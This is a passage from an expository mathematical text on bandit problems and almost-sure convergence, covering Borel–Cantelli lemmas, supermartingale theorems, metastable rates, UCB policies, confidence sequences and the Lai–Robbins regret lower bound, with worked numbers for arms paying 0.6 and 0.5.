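The chance that the guarantee fails in any block from m₀ on is at most 2^(1−m₀). Suppose it holds in all of them, and consider a stage T in block m + 1, with m ≥ m₀. The blocks before m contain at most δ_m T stages in total, and block m contains at most δ_m T bad stages. Block m + 1 has also had at most δ_m T bad stages, because either its waiting time is not yet over and it has had fewer than K_{m+1} ≤ δ_m T stages, or the guarantee applies and at most a share δ_{m+1} of its stages so far have been bad. So at most 3δ_m T stages have been bad by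 stage T. For any δ > 0, some m₀ makes both 3 × 2^(−m₀) and 2^(1−m₀) at most δ, so the policy is optimal.

The explicit rate in Theorem 3.1 makes this schedule possible. The player can calculate every K_m before the first stage, without knowing the payoffs or Nature's strategy, and set the block lengths accordingly. The resulting policy has a common K for each δ, and its share of good stages tends to 1 almost surely in every environment of the model. But with n = 2 and the shortest blocks that satisfy these conditions, the calculation guarantees 90% good stages, with probability at least 90%, only after about 2.3 billion stages. The policy designed for δ = 0.1 alone needs about 159,000. A more careful schedule would narrow the difference.

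## How is a guarantee with probability one proved, and does the proof contain a rate?

The waiting times in Monderer and Tennenholtz's theorem come from exponential bounds that hold for every payoff function. Many other proofs of guarantees with probability one use general limit theorems, chiefly the Borel–Cantelli lemmas, the strong law of large numbers and the convergence theorem for supermartingales. A waiting time can sometimes be extracted from such a proof, but in other cases no algorithm can compute one.

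### The Borel–Cantelli lemmas

Let A(1), A(2), … be events, such as mistakes at stages 1, 2 and so on. By the first Borel–Cantelli lemma, if their probabilities have a finite sum, almost surely only finitely many occur. The probability that at least one of A(m), A(m+1), … occurs is at most P(A(m)) + P(A(m+1)) + …, which tends to zero as m grows because it is the tail of a convergent series.

A waiting time for the series is therefore also a waiting time for the events, as Arthan and Oliva (2020) point out in *On the Borel-Cantelli Lemmas, the Erdős-Rényi Theorem, and the Kochen-Stone Theorem*. The events need not be independent. If the probability of a mistake at stage t is 1/t², the tail of the series bounds the probability of any mistake from stage m on by less than 1/(m − 1). This is only slightly more than 1/m, the exact probability when mistakes are independent.

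A bound on the sum of the mistake probabilities does not give a rate. Suppose a player makes a mistake with probability 1/2 at a single stage M and at no other stage. The sum is 1/2 whatever M is, but M could come later than any waiting time chosen without knowing it.

By the second lemma, if the events are independent and their probabilities have an infinite sum, then almost surely infinitely many of them occur. Since 1 − p is at most e^(−p), the chance that none of A(m), …, A(n) occurs is at most exp(−(P(A(m)) + … + P(A(n)))). This also gives an explicit bound if one can calculate how fast the sum grows. For independent mistakes with probability 1/t, the bound is m/(n + 1), close to the exact probability (m − 1)/n from before.

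The Kochen–Stone theorem drops the assumption of independence. It gives a lower bound on the probability that infinitely many events occur, based on how often pairs of them occur together. For this theorem, Arthan and Oliva construct events with computable probabilities for which no algorithm can compute the corresponding waiting time.

### The strong law of large numbers

By the strong law, the average of independent payoffs from one distribution with a finite mean converges almost surely to that mean. For payoffs of 0 and 1, this follows from the first Borel–Cantelli lemma. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard exponential bound, the average of the first k payoffs is off by ε or more with probability at most 2exp(−2kε²). These probabilities have a finite sum, and their tail from k = K on is

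2exp(−2Kε²) / (1 − exp(−2ε²)).

With ε = 0.05, the tail is below 0.05 at K = 1,800, which explains the 1,800 pulls mentioned earlier for such arms.

If we know only that the payoffs have a finite variance σ², the simplest bound is Chebyshev's, σ²/(kε²), and its sum over all k is infinite. One solution is to apply the lemma only at k = 1, 4, 9 and so on, where the bounds have a finite sum. If payoffs are never negative, their total cannot fall, so the average at any k between j² and (j+1)² is at least j²/(j+1)² times the average at j², and at most (j+1)²/j² times the average at (j+1)². Both factors tend to 1, so the average converges along all k. For payoffs that can be negative, the proof treats the positive and negative parts separately. *Quantitative Strong Laws of Large Numbers* (Neri, 2024) credits this idea to Etemadi.

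Explicit bounds exist for this case too. By an inequality of Hájek and Rényi, the probability that the average is off by more than ε at the nth pull or any later one is at most 2σ²/(nε²). For arms that pay 0 or 1, σ² is at most 1/4, so the waiting time for ε = δ = 0.05 is 4,000 pulls instead of 1,800. For payoffs that are only pairwise independent, Neri proves a bound that also falls like 1/n, but its constant is much larger and the waiting time is about 31 million pulls. In general, the bound cannot be improved to a higher power of 1/n, even for independent payoffs from one distribution with finite variance.

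A faster rate in the limit can be less useful than a slower one with an explicit constant. For independent payoffs from one distribution with finite variance, a result of Baum and Katz implies that n times the probability of a deviation after round n tends to zero. This is stronger for large n than the Hájek–Rényi bound, but Neri notes that it supplies no constant, so one cannot calculate a waiting time from it.

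When the payoffs are assumed only to have a finite mean, the usual proof replaces the kth payoff by 0 if it exceeds k. For non-negative payoffs, the probabilities of replacement add up to at most the mean, so by the first Borel–Cantelli lemma only finitely many replacements occur, with probability one. This step gives no bound on the waiting time, because it bounds the whole sum but not its tail. Take again the arm whose payoff is m with probability 1/m and 0 otherwise. Its kth payoff exceeds k with probability 1/m for every k below m. These probabilities add up to less than 1 for every m, but when m is large, most of the sum comes from large k.

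Kolmogorov's version of the strong law allows independent payoffs with different distributions, provided that the variance of the nth payoff divided by n² has a finite sum over n. Its classical proof uses Kronecker's lemma, which states that if the series x₁/1 + x₂/2 + x₃/3 + … converges, then (x₁ + … + xₙ)/n tends to zero. *A finitary Kronecker's lemma and large deviations* (2024) shows that this convergence to zero does not always have a computable rate. In a related theorem for pairwise independent payoffs, Neri obtains an explicit waiting time by assuming that a rate of convergence for the series of variances is also given.

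### Forced exploration

In a bandit problem, the strong law applies only to arms that the player keeps pulling. A player who always pulls the arm with the highest average payoff so far may abandon a better arm after a few bad payoffs and never return to it.

Robbins (1952), in *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments*, first considers a player who stays with an arm after a win and switches after a loss. With the 0.6 and 0.5 arms, this player spends 5/9 of the stages on the better arm in the long run and earns about 0.556 per stage, compared with 0.55 for alternating between the arms. The improvement is small because the player bases each choice only on the last payoff and ignores all earlier ones.

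Robbins then fixes in advance two non-overlapping sequences of stages, so sparse that their combined share of the first n stages tends to zero. The player pulls one arm at the stages in the first sequence, the other arm at the stages in the second, and the leader at all remaining stages. Trying every action on a fixed schedule, regardless of the data, is called *forced exploration*. The square-number player from the beginning follows such a policy.

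The argument for that player works for every such policy. If the means differ, the worse arm's share of pulls almost surely tends to zero, so the player's average payoff tends to the higher mean. If the means are equal, the average payoff tends to their common value however the player divides the pulls.

### The g-forcing theorem

Cowan and Katehakis replace the fixed stages with a minimum number of pulls for each arm. Their *g-forcing policy* uses a function g that is positive, increasing, unbounded, concave and differentiable, with g(t)/t tending to zero. Examples are √t and, apart from the first few stages, ln t or ln ln t. The player first pulls each arm once. After t stages, if any arm has been pulled fewer than g(t) times, the player pulls the arm with the fewest pulls. Otherwise the player pulls the leader.

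Let R(n) be the pseudo-regret after n stages, and let S be the sum of the gaps between the best arm's mean and each worse arm's mean. The theorem is that R(n)/g(n) tends to S almost surely, however slowly g grows. To prove it, let N_i(t) be the number of times the player pulls arm i in the first t stages, let k be the number of arms, and fix an ε between 0 and 1.

1. *Every arm gets enough pulls.* Because g is concave and g(t)/t tends to zero, the slope of g tends to zero. From some stage on, g therefore grows by less than ε over any k + 1 stages. Whenever some arm has fewer than g(t) pulls, at most k forced pulls raise the lowest count by one, which is more than g grows in the meantime. So the lowest count eventually catches up with g. After that, it can fall behind only when g passes a whole number, and then by less than ε before the next forced pulls restore it. From some stage on, N_i(t)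 ≥ g(t) − ε for every arm, in every run.
2. *The best arm takes the lead for good.* Since g is unbounded, the player pulls every arm infinitely often. By the strong law, the averages almost surely converge to the means, so from some stage τ on the leader is always a best arm. The stage τ is random.
3. *The worse arms get no more pulls than necessary.* After τ, the player pulls a worse arm only when its count is below g(t). Such a pull cannot raise the count above g(t) rounded up to a whole number. A worse arm may already have had more pulls than this by stage τ, but then the player leaves it alone until g has caught up.

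So for each worse arm i, N_i(n) eventually lies between g(n) − ε and g(n) rounded up. Multiplying these bounds by the gaps and summing over the worse arms gives bounds on R(n), and dividing those by g(n) shows that R(n)/g(n) converges to S.

The proof's only assumption about the payoffs is that each arm's average converges, so an arm's payoffs need not be independent of one another. In the two-arm example, S is 0.1. With g(t) = ln t, if the player's averages have settled and there are no excess pulls left to work off, the player will have pulled the worse arm at most 14 times in a million stages, for a pseudo-regret of at most 1.4.

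Cowan and Katehakis prove a similar theorem for a policy that adds g(t)/N_i(t) to each arm's average and pulls the arm with the highest total. The policy pulls a worse arm with gap Δ about g(n)/Δ times, and each pull adds Δ to the pseudo-regret. Every worse arm therefore contributes about g(n), whatever its gap. If there is a single best arm, the ratio R(n)/g(n) tends to the number of arms minus one.

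### How long do the averages take to settle?

All the randomness in the proof is in the settling stage τ, which depends on how many pulls each arm needs before its average stays close to its mean. Cowan and Katehakis call this number "random and unknowable to the investigator", but one can bound it with more information about the arms. For the 0.6 and 0.5 arms, with probability at least 0.9, both averages stay within 0.05 of their means from the 1,800th pull on, so the better arm has the higher average.

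With g(t) = √t, the forced pulls bring each arm to 1,800 pulls after about 3.24 million stages. With g(t) = ln t, this takes about e^1800 stages, a number with 782 digits. A slower-growing g makes the eventual pseudo-regret smaller but this bound on the settling time longer.

The player may also have pulled the worse arm too often early on. Suppose g(t) = √t and the worse arm has led for most of the first 3.24 million stages. Then R(n)/g(n) does not come close to S until √n is comparable to the millions of pulls of that arm, which can take about ten trillion stages. Typical runs settle far sooner than these bounds suggest, but the other runs can make the expected regret much larger than g(n).

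### Supermartingales

Many learning algorithms keep an estimate and adjust it after each observation, so successive estimates depend on one another. Proofs that the estimates converge often use a *supermartingale*, a sequence of random quantities whose expected next value, given the past, is never above the current value. A gambler's fortune in fair or unfavourable games is an example.

Doob proved that a nonnegative supermartingale converges almost surely. The proof can be explained by treating the supermartingale as a share price and fixing two levels a < b. A trader buys when the price is at or below a and sells when it next reaches b. No such strategy has a positive expected profit. Each completed round earns at least b − a, and an unfinished round loses at most a, since the price cannot fall below 0. The expected number of completed rounds is therefore at most a/(b − a). So, almost surely,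 the price rises from a to b only finitely often for every pair of rational levels a < b, which rules out endless oscillation. The price also almost surely stays bounded, because Ville's inequality says that the chance it ever reaches c is at most its initial mean divided by c.

This argument limits how often the price moves, but not when. Suppose a gambler holds 1 until stage M and then stakes it all on a fair coin toss, ending with 0 or 2. The gambler's fortune changes only once, but M can be as large as we like, so convergence can be arbitrarily slow.

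Robbins and Siegmund extended Doob's theorem in 1971 to sequences that may rise slightly on average. Let X(n), A(n), B(n) and C(n) be non-negative random quantities with finite means, determined by what has happened up to stage n, and suppose that

E[X(n+1) | past] ≤ (1 + A(n))X(n) − B(n) + C(n).

If the sum of all A(n) and the sum of all C(n) are almost surely finite, then almost surely X(n) converges and the sum of all B(n) is finite. In applications, X(n) usually measures the distance from a target, B(n) is the progress made at stage n, and the other two terms come from noise. To prove this, one divides out the factors 1 + A(n) and subtracts the accumulated errors C(n), which leaves a supermartingale. This supermartingale may be negative, so one stops it when the accumulated errors pass a fixed level, applies Doob's theorem, and then lets the level tend to infinity.

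Estimating an arm's mean μ is a simple case. After each payoff, the player moves the estimate x(n) a fraction s(n) of the way towards that payoff. Let X(n) be the squared error (x(n) − μ)², and let σ² be the variance of the payoffs. Then

E[X(n+1) | past] = (1 + s(n)²)X(n) − 2s(n)X(n) + s(n)²σ².

If the squares s(n)² have a finite sum, the theorem applies, so X(n) converges and the sum of all s(n)X(n) is finite. If the steps s(n) also have an infinite sum, X(n) must converge to 0, since with any other limit the sum of s(n)X(n) would be infinite. With s(n) = 1/(n + 1), the estimate is the ordinary average, and this argument gives another proof of the strong law for payoffs with finite variance.

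Liu, Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Extensions of Robbins-Siegmund Theorem with Applications in Reinforcement Learning*, give an example in which the errors do not have a finite sum. At each stage X(n) is multiplied by 1 − (n+1)^(−3/4), and with probability 1/(n+1) it also jumps up by (n+1)^(1/4). The expected jump tends to zero, but the sum of the expected jumps is infinite. By the second Borel–Cantelli lemma, infinitely many jumps occur, and their sizes grow without bound, so X(n) is almost surely unbounded.

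Some results called "almost sure convergence rates" are still limit guarantees. Liu and colleagues quote a theorem of Karandikar and Vidyasagar that gives conditions under which n^η X(n) tends to 0 almost surely, for some η between 0 and 1. Roughly, the progress B(n) must exceed ηX(n)/n, and the errors C(n) must still have a finite sum after being multiplied by n^η. An arm's average satisfies these conditions for every η below 1, so its squared error eventually stays below n^(−η). The theorem gives the order of the decay but no bound on when it begins.

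### Why there may be no computable rate

As Neri and Powell point out, Specker's sequences are also supermartingales, so even a single, fully specified supermartingale may have no computable waiting time. In one such sequence, the nth term is 1 minus the sum of 2^(−i) over all programs i ≤ n that halt within n steps, where all computer programs are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Each term is computable. The terms never increase, so the sequence is a supermartingale, although it involves no randomness.

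Suppose an algorithm could compute, for every i, a stage K ≥ i after which the sequence changes by less than 2^(−i). If program i had not halted within K steps, it would never halt, because halting later would lower the sequence by 2^(−i). The algorithm would therefore decide which programs halt, and Turing proved that no algorithm can do this.

### Metastable rates

Neri, Oliva and Pischke observe that direct rates of almost sure convergence are generally available only in special circumstances, but that large classes of proofs can yield a weaker kind of bound. This bound uses an idea that Terence Tao named *metastability*. One looks for a stage at which a long stable stretch begins, rather than a stage after which the sequence is stable forever.

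A sequence is metastable if, for every ε > 0 and every function L that assigns a length to each stage, there is a stage n such that any two terms between stages n and n + L(n) differ by less than ε. This is equivalent to convergence. Every convergent sequence is metastable. If a sequence does not converge, then for some ε every stage n is followed by two terms that differ by at least ε. Choosing each L(n) large enough to include those two terms shows that the sequence is not metastable.

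A *metastable rate* is a bound on n in terms of ε and L. The bound is easy to find for a sequence that never increases and stays between 0 and 1. For example, if ε = 0.1 and L(n) = 1,000, we can divide the stages into successive stretches of length 1,000. At most ten of them can contain a drop of 0.1 or more, so at least one of the first eleven is stable, and it begins no later than stage 10,000. The same bound holds for Specker's sequences.

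Random sequences also have a chance of failure δ, which Neri and Powell handle with a counting argument. Suppose the sequence makes at most F separate changes of size ε or more, on average over all runs. If each of the first m stretches contained such a change with probability at least δ, the average number of changes would be at least mδ. So once m exceeds F/δ, at least one of these stretches has a probability greater than 1 − δ of being stable.

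A related argument based on crossings between levels gives a metastable rate for every supermartingale whose mean absolute value stays below some M. The number of stretches needed is at most a constant times (M/(δε))². According to *A Quantitative Robbins-Siegmund Theorem* (Neri and Powell, 2024), the constant is at most 200 for non-negative supermartingales with M > 1. With M close to 1 and ε = δ = 0.1, the bound is about two million stretches, or two billion stages if each stretch has length 1,000.

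The bound does not depend on the distribution of the supermartingale, but it does not show that the process has settled. If the gambler waits until stage M to stake everything, only one stretch can contain the bet, so at least one of the first two stretches is stable, whatever M is. But when M is large, the fortune is stable for a long time and then goes to 0 or 2.

Neri and Powell's main theorem gives a metastable rate for the Robbins–Siegmund theorem. The inputs are a bound on the mean of X(0) and, for every δ, levels that the product of the factors 1 + A(n) and the sum of the errors C(n) reach with probability less than δ. The timing of the errors doesn't matter, so bounds on the totals are enough here, although they were not enough to give a waiting time in the Borel–Cantelli lemma.

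The theorem also gives an explicit bound on the sum of the B(n), which holds with probability greater than 1 − δ. In the estimation example, B(n) = 2s(n)X(n). If the squared error stayed at or above ε until the steps s(n) added up to b, the sum of the B(n) would be at least 2εb. So once 2εb exceeds the bound, the squared error has fallen below ε at least once with probability greater than 1 − δ, though it may rise again later.

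### Conditions that restore a full rate

With more information, one can also bound the time after which the estimate stays close. Neri, Pischke and Powell (2025), in *An Abstract Effective Convergence Theorem for Stochastic Processes*, consider inequalities of the form

E[X(n+1) | past] ≤ (1 + a(n))X(n) − u(n)V(n) + C(n),

where a(n) and u(n) are fixed non-negative numbers and V(n) is a non-negative random quantity. They obtain explicit rates for convergence to 0, both in mean and almost surely, if one knows

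- upper bounds on the mean of X(0), on the product of all factors 1 + a(n) and on the sum of the expected errors;
- for every ε, a stage from which the remaining expected errors add up to less than ε;
- for every starting stage and every b, a later stage by which the u(n) have added up to at least b;
- for every ε, how small the mean of V(n) must be to ensure that the mean of X(n) is below ε.

The total expected progress, the sum of u(n) times the mean of V(n), cannot exceed a known bound. Since the u(n) add up to any given amount by a known time, the mean of V(n) must become small by a stage that can be calculated, and the last condition implies that the mean of X(n) does too. The search for this stage starts late enough that the remaining errors are small. After correction for those errors, X(n) is a supermartingale with a small mean, so by Ville's inequality it is unlikely ever to become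 large again. Doob's theorem alone does not justify this step, because a supermartingale may stay near one value for a while and later settle at another, whereas here the only possible limit is 0.

The last condition can also use the mean of a slower-growing function of X(n), such as its square root. This covers a gambler who stakes everything on a fair coin at every stage. The mean fortune stays at 1, but the mean of its square root is multiplied by about 0.71 at each toss, which is enough to give an explicit almost sure rate.

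Neri, Pischke and Powell obtain bounds that fall like 1/n when the mean of V(n) is at least a fixed multiple of the mean of X(n), the expected errors fall like 1/n², and the u(n) are large enough. An arm's average meets these conditions from the first pull on. Working through the constants shows that the chance that the average is off by ε or more at some pull from the nth on is at most 4σ²/((n + 1)ε²). For arms that pay 0 or 1, with ε = δ = 0.05, the waiting time is about 8,000 pulls, twice the figure from the Hájek–Rényi inequality. To know when the better of two arms will have the higher average from then on, the player also needs a lower bound on the gap between their means, because ε can be at most half the gap.

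## How is an explicit rate proved, and what shows that it cannot be faster?

To prove a rate for a bandit problem, one usually bounds how far each arm's observed average payoff can be from its true mean, and then counts how often this error can mislead the player. To prove that no reasonable policy does better, one compares two problems that look the same until the player tries a neglected arm. For arms with means 0.6 and 0.5, both methods give an expected regret that grows like the logarithm of time, and the best possible constant multiplying the logarithm is about 4.9.

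### Hoeffding's inequality

Hoeffding's inequality, which gave the earlier waiting time of 1,800 pulls, holds for any independent payoffs between 0 and 1 with the same mean μ. For any fixed number of pulls s and any ε > 0,

P(average of s payoffs ≥ μ + ε) ≤ exp(−2sε²).

The same bound holds for an average of μ − ε or less. The proof uses the inequality E[exp(λ(X − μ))] ≤ exp(λ²/8), which holds for every λ > 0 and every payoff X between 0 and 1 with mean μ. If S is the total of s independent payoffs, then exp(λ(S − sμ)) has mean at most exp(sλ²/8). This exponential is at least exp(λsε) when the average is at least μ + ε, so by Markov's inequality the probability of such an average is at most exp(sλ²/8 − λsε). Setting λ = 4ε gives the bound exp(−2sε²).

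We can also fix the failure probability δ and solve for ε. With probability at least 1 − δ, the mean lies below the average plus √(ln(1/δ)/(2s)). This sum is an *upper confidence bound* for the mean.

### The UCB policy

A UCB policy pulls the arm with the highest upper confidence bound, so it treats every arm as if it were as good as the data plausibly allow. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, analyse a simple version, UCB1. The player first pulls each arm once. After t stages, an arm with s pulls has the index

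average payoff + √(2 ln t / s),

and the player pulls the arm with the highest index. An arm can have a high index because it has paid well or because the player has rarely tried it. While the player neglects an arm, its index keeps rising with ln t, so the player eventually returns to it.

For two arms with gap Δ, the expected regret after n stages is at most

(8 ln n)/Δ + (1 + π²/3)Δ

for every n. With more arms, each worse arm adds a term of this form. The proof counts the pulls of the worse arm.

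1. Suppose that after t stages the player has pulled the better arm s times and the worse arm r times, and now pulls the worse arm. Then at least one of three things is true. The better arm's average is below its mean by √(2 ln t / s) or more, the worse arm's average is above its mean by √(2 ln t / r) or more, or Δ is less than 2√(2 ln t / r). Otherwise the better arm would have the higher index.
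2. Once the worse arm has had 8 ln n / Δ² pulls, Δ is no longer less than 2√(2 ln t / r) at any stage up to n. Any further pull requires an unusually large error in one of the averages.
3. For given s and r, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability of each such error by exp(−4 ln t) = 1/t⁴. The actual numbers of pulls are random and depend on the payoffs, so the inequality does not apply to them directly. The proof therefore adds up the probabilities for all possible pairs s and r. There are at most t² pairs, which gives at most 2/t² for each stage.
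4. The sum of 2/t² over all t is π²/3. The expected number of pulls of the worse arm is therefore at most 8 ln n / Δ² + 1 + π²/3, where the 1 allows for rounding. Multiplying by Δ gives the bound.

For the 0.6 and 0.5 arms, the UCB1 bound is 80 ln n + 0.43, or about 1,106 after a million stages. The bound is weak at first. A player who alternates between the arms loses an average of 0.05 per stage, and the bound falls below that player's total loss only after about 15,400 stages. Unlike the g-forcing theorem, however, the bound has no random settling time.

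UCB2, a more complicated policy in the same paper, pulls each chosen arm for a batch of rounds, and an arm's batches grow exponentially. The leading constant in its bound can be made as close to 1/(2Δ) as one likes, which is 5 in the example instead of 80. But another constant in the bound grows without limit as the leading constant approaches 1/(2Δ).

The paper also analyses a player who usually pulls the arm with the best average so far but explores at stage n with probability proportional to 1/n. If this player knows a lower bound on the gap and explores enough, the chance of a mistake at stage n is of order 1/n. In simulations of 100,000 plays, averaged over 100 runs, this policy was almost always the best when well tuned, but its performance worsened quickly when the exploration rate was wrong.

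### From one time to all times

Hoeffding's inequality applies to a number of pulls fixed in advance. If a player uses it to compute a 95% interval for an arm's mean after every pull, each interval has at least a 95% chance of containing the mean, but the chance that all of them do is zero. By the law of the iterated logarithm, the average of t independent payoffs with standard deviation σ almost surely differs from the mean by close to σ√(2 ln ln t / t) for infinitely many t. An interval that extends c/√t on each side therefore almost surely misses the mean infinitely often, however large c is.

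*Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2018) describes the same problem in online experiments that compare two versions of a product. Experimenters often watch the results continuously but use methods designed for a fixed sample size, which makes false positives much more common. A *confidence sequence* avoids this because it is a sequence of intervals that, with probability at least 1 − δ, all contain the mean.

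The simplest way to construct a confidence sequence is to apply a union bound over time. The interval at time t has a failure probability of at most δ/(t(t+1)). These bounds add up to δ, so the chance that any interval fails is at most δ. Hoeffding's inequality then gives a width of order √(ln t / t).

This is wasteful, because averages at neighbouring times are nearly equal and tend to fail together. A supermartingale can cover many times at once. If S(t) is the total of the first t payoffs, exp(λ(S(t) − tμ) − tλ²/8) is a non-negative supermartingale with mean at most 1. By Ville's inequality, it ever reaches 1/δ with probability at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, at every t,

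S(t) − tμ < ln(1/δ)/λ + λt/8.

The right-hand side is a straight line in t. Divided by t, it never falls below λ/8, so each line is useful only around one time scale. *Stitching* uses a different line on each of the stretches 1–2, 2–4, 4–8 and so on, and divides δ among the stretches instead of among individual times. Only about log₂ t stretches have begun by time t, so if the kth stretch gets a share of δ proportional to 1/k^1.4, the extra term from the union bound is of order ln ln t instead of ln t.

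Averaging the supermartingales over many values of λ gives another supermartingale. For a *normal mixture*, the width is again of order √(ln t / t), but the constants are smaller than for the simple union, and a parameter ρ sets where the bound is tightest. The following table gives the distance from the average payoff to each end of the interval for payoffs between 0 and 1, with δ = 0.05 and ρ = 100.

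| Method | Distance | t = 100 | t = 10,000 | t = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed time | √(ln(2/δ) / (2t)) | 0.136 | 0.0136 | 0.00136 |
| Union over time | √(ln(2t(t+1)/δ) / (2t)) | 0.254 | 0.0332 | 0.00396 |
| Stitching | 0.85 √((ln ln(2t) + 0.72 ln(10.4/δ)) / t) | 0.200 | 0.0211 | 0.00217 |
| Normal mixture | √((t/4 + ρ) ln((t/4 + ρ)/(δ²ρ))) / t | 0.279 | 0.0155 | 0.00186 |

The stitched and mixture formulas are from Howard and colleagues, but rescaled to payoffs between 0 and 1. With these settings, the mixture bound is narrower than the stitched bound from a few hundred pulls to about 400 million, even though the stitched bound shrinks faster in the limit. *Closed-form empirical Bernstein confidence sequences for scalars and matrices* (2025) treats iterated-logarithm bounds as mostly of theoretical interest, because they tend to be looser at practical sample sizes.

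No confidence sequence can shrink faster than order √(ln ln t / t), since the sample average deviates from the mean by that much infinitely often. *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) adds that a bound that is tighter at late times must be looser at early ones, because one total failure probability is divided among all times. In an example in *Catoni-style confidence sequences for heavy-tailed mean estimation* (2022), a simple union bound requires 880 observations to establish that a mean is positive, while a purpose-built confidence sequence requires 246.

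For a policy, it also matters what the logarithm counts. Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill (2017), in *Unifying PAC and Regret*, compare two widths for repeated learning tasks, where T is the total number of episodes so far and n is the number of times the player has tried a particular action in a particular state:

- √(log T / n) grows while the player neglects the action, so the player tries every action in every state infinitely often.
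- √(log log n / n) changes only when the player tries the action, so an action can drop out for good.

UCB1 uses a width of the first kind. Dann and colleagues use the second kind to construct a uniform-PAC algorithm.

### Two problems that look alike

To see whether a better policy could lose less than a multiple of ln n, consider two problems in which arm 1 has mean 0.6. Arm 2 has mean 0.5 in the first problem and 0.7 in the second. Arm 1's payoffs have the same distribution in both, so only pulls of arm 2 help to tell the problems apart.

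If arm 2 has won w times in m pulls, the observed run is

(0.5/0.7)^w × (0.5/0.3)^(m−w)

times as probable in the first problem as in the second. The player's own choices cancel out, because the policy reacts to the same history in the same way. In the first problem, the logarithm of this ratio grows on average by kl(0.5, 0.7) ≈ 0.087 per pull of arm 2, where

kl(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

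is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* between two arms that pay 1 with probabilities p and q.

This ratio converts probabilities in one problem into probabilities in the other, a method known as *change of measure*. Suppose that in the first problem the player typically stops pulling arm 2 after ten pulls. The log ratio is then around 0.87, so such runs are only about e^0.87 ≈ 2.4 times less probable in the second problem. Arm 2 is the better arm there, so the player would often abandon it by mistake and lose 0.1 at every later stage. To keep the expected loss from this mistake small over n stages, its probability must be of order 1/n, apart from smaller factors. The log ratio must then reach about ln n, which takes about ln n / 0.087 ≈ 11.5 ln n pulls of arm 2 in the first problem.

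### The Lai–Robbins bound

An alternative in which arm 2 is only slightly better than arm 1 is harder to rule out, and so gives a stronger bound. Lai and Robbins (1985), in *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules*, consider policies whose expected regret grows more slowly than n^a for every a > 0, in every problem of a given class. For arms that pay 0 or 1, the class contains every combination of means strictly between 0 and 1. They prove that for such a policy, in any problem where the arms are not all equally good, the expected regret divided by ln n is in the limit at least the sum over the worse arms of

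(gap of the arm) / kl(mean of the arm, best mean).

A short derivation uses an inequality from Garivier, Ménard and Stoltz (2016), in *Explore First, Exploit Next*. Let N be the number of pulls of arm 2 in n stages. Let E be the expectation when arm 2 has mean 0.5, and E′ the expectation when it has some mean q > 0.6. The inequality gives

E[N] × kl(0.5, q) ≥ kl(E[N]/n, E′[N]/n).

The left side is the divergence between the distributions of the whole run in the two problems, and only pulls of arm 2 contribute to it. The right side uses only the share N/n, so it cannot be larger, because discarding data cannot increase the divergence.

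In the first problem, a covered policy has sublinear regret, so E[N]/n tends to 0. In the second problem, each pull of arm 1 costs q − 0.6, so the expected share of such pulls, 1 − E′[N]/n, is eventually below n^(a−1) for every a > 0. Since kl(x, y) is at least (1 − x) ln(1/(1 − y)) − ln 2, the right side is at least (1 − a) ln n, up to lower-order terms. So E[N]/ln n is in the limit at least (1 − a)/kl(0.5, q). We can let a tend to 0 and q tend to 0.6, which gives 1/kl(0.5, 0.6). Here

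kl(0.5, 0.6) = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.4) ≈ 0.0204,

so the player must pull the worse arm about 49 ln n times on average. At a cost of 0.1 each, the expected regret is at least about 4.9 ln n.

Lai and Robbins's original proof also shows that, for any c below 49, the probability of fewer than c ln n pulls of the worse arm tends to zero. A g-forcing policy with g(t) = ln ln t makes far fewer pulls of that arm, so it is outside the class the theorem covers.

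### Which policies does the bound cover?

The condition must hold in all problems, because a policy of always pulling arm 1 has no regret when arm 1 is better. When arm 1 is worse, this policy loses a fixed amount per stage, so its regret is linear and the theorem does not apply to it.

A weaker condition also gives a lower bound, but with a smaller constant. If the expected regret in every problem is known only to be at most of order √n, the derivation still works with a = 1/2, so the policy must lose at least about 2.45 ln n on the 0.6 and 0.5 arms.

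The class must also contain an alternative in which arm 2 is better than arm 1. If the player knows that no arm has a mean above 0.6, no such alternative exists, and the lower bound gives no information. Garivier and colleagues point to later work showing that a player who knows the best mean can keep the expected regret bounded.

Lai and Robbins construct policies that attain the constant in the classes they study. At each stage, the player takes the next arm in rotation and compares its upper confidence bound with the estimated mean of the leader, which is the arm with the highest estimated mean among those with at least a fixed share of the pulls. The player pulls the next arm if that arm's bound is at least as high as the leader's estimated mean, and otherwise pulls the leader. Lai's *Adaptive Treatment Allocation and the Multi-Armed Bandit Problem* develops related rules that also performed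 well in simulations over moderate numbers of stages.

The shape of the confidence bound affects the constant multiplying ln n. Hoeffding's inequality treats all payoffs between 0 and 1 alike, while Lai and Robbins use the actual distributions. For means 0.6 and 0.5 the difference is small: UCB2's limit is 50 ln n pulls, and Lai and Robbins's is close to 49 ln n. For means 0.05 and 0.04, UCB2's limit is 5,000 ln n and Lai and Robbins's is about 890 ln n.

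The theorem describes the limit and sets no minimum loss at any particular stage. Garivier and colleagues simulated Thompson sampling, a bandit policy that draws each arm's mean from its current probability distribution and pulls the arm with the highest draw. With six arms whose means ranged from 0.005 to 0.05, the regret stayed far below the asymptotic "lower bound" unless the number of stages was extremely large. They prove that regret is nearly linear at first, while the player has too few observations to distinguish the arms. Regret grows logarithmically only in the last phase, which an application may never reach.

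### Why are both log n and √n correct?

The UCB1 bound 8 ln n / Δ tends to infinity as the gap shrinks. But the regret can never exceed Δn, even if the player always pulls the worse arm. The smaller of these two quantities is largest when Δ = √(8 ln n / n), so for two arms the expected regret is at most

√(8n ln n) + 4.3,

whatever the gap. After a million stages this is about 10,500, far more than the 1,106 for a gap of 0.1. However, the player can calculate it in advance without knowing the gap.

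A bound of this kind cannot grow more slowly than the square root of n. *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2002) proves that for every policy, every number of arms K ≥ 2 and every n ≥ K, some problem has an expected regret of at least √(Kn)/20. The proof uses problems in which one arm, chosen at random, gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/2 + ε, and every other arm does so with probability 1/2.

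The proof compares this with a problem in which all arms pay 1 with probability 1/2. There the player pulls an arm n/K times on average. By a change of measure, making an arm slightly better cannot greatly increase how often the player pulls it. The resulting bound on the expected regret is

ε × (n − n/K − (n/2)√(−(n/K) ln(1 − 4ε²))).

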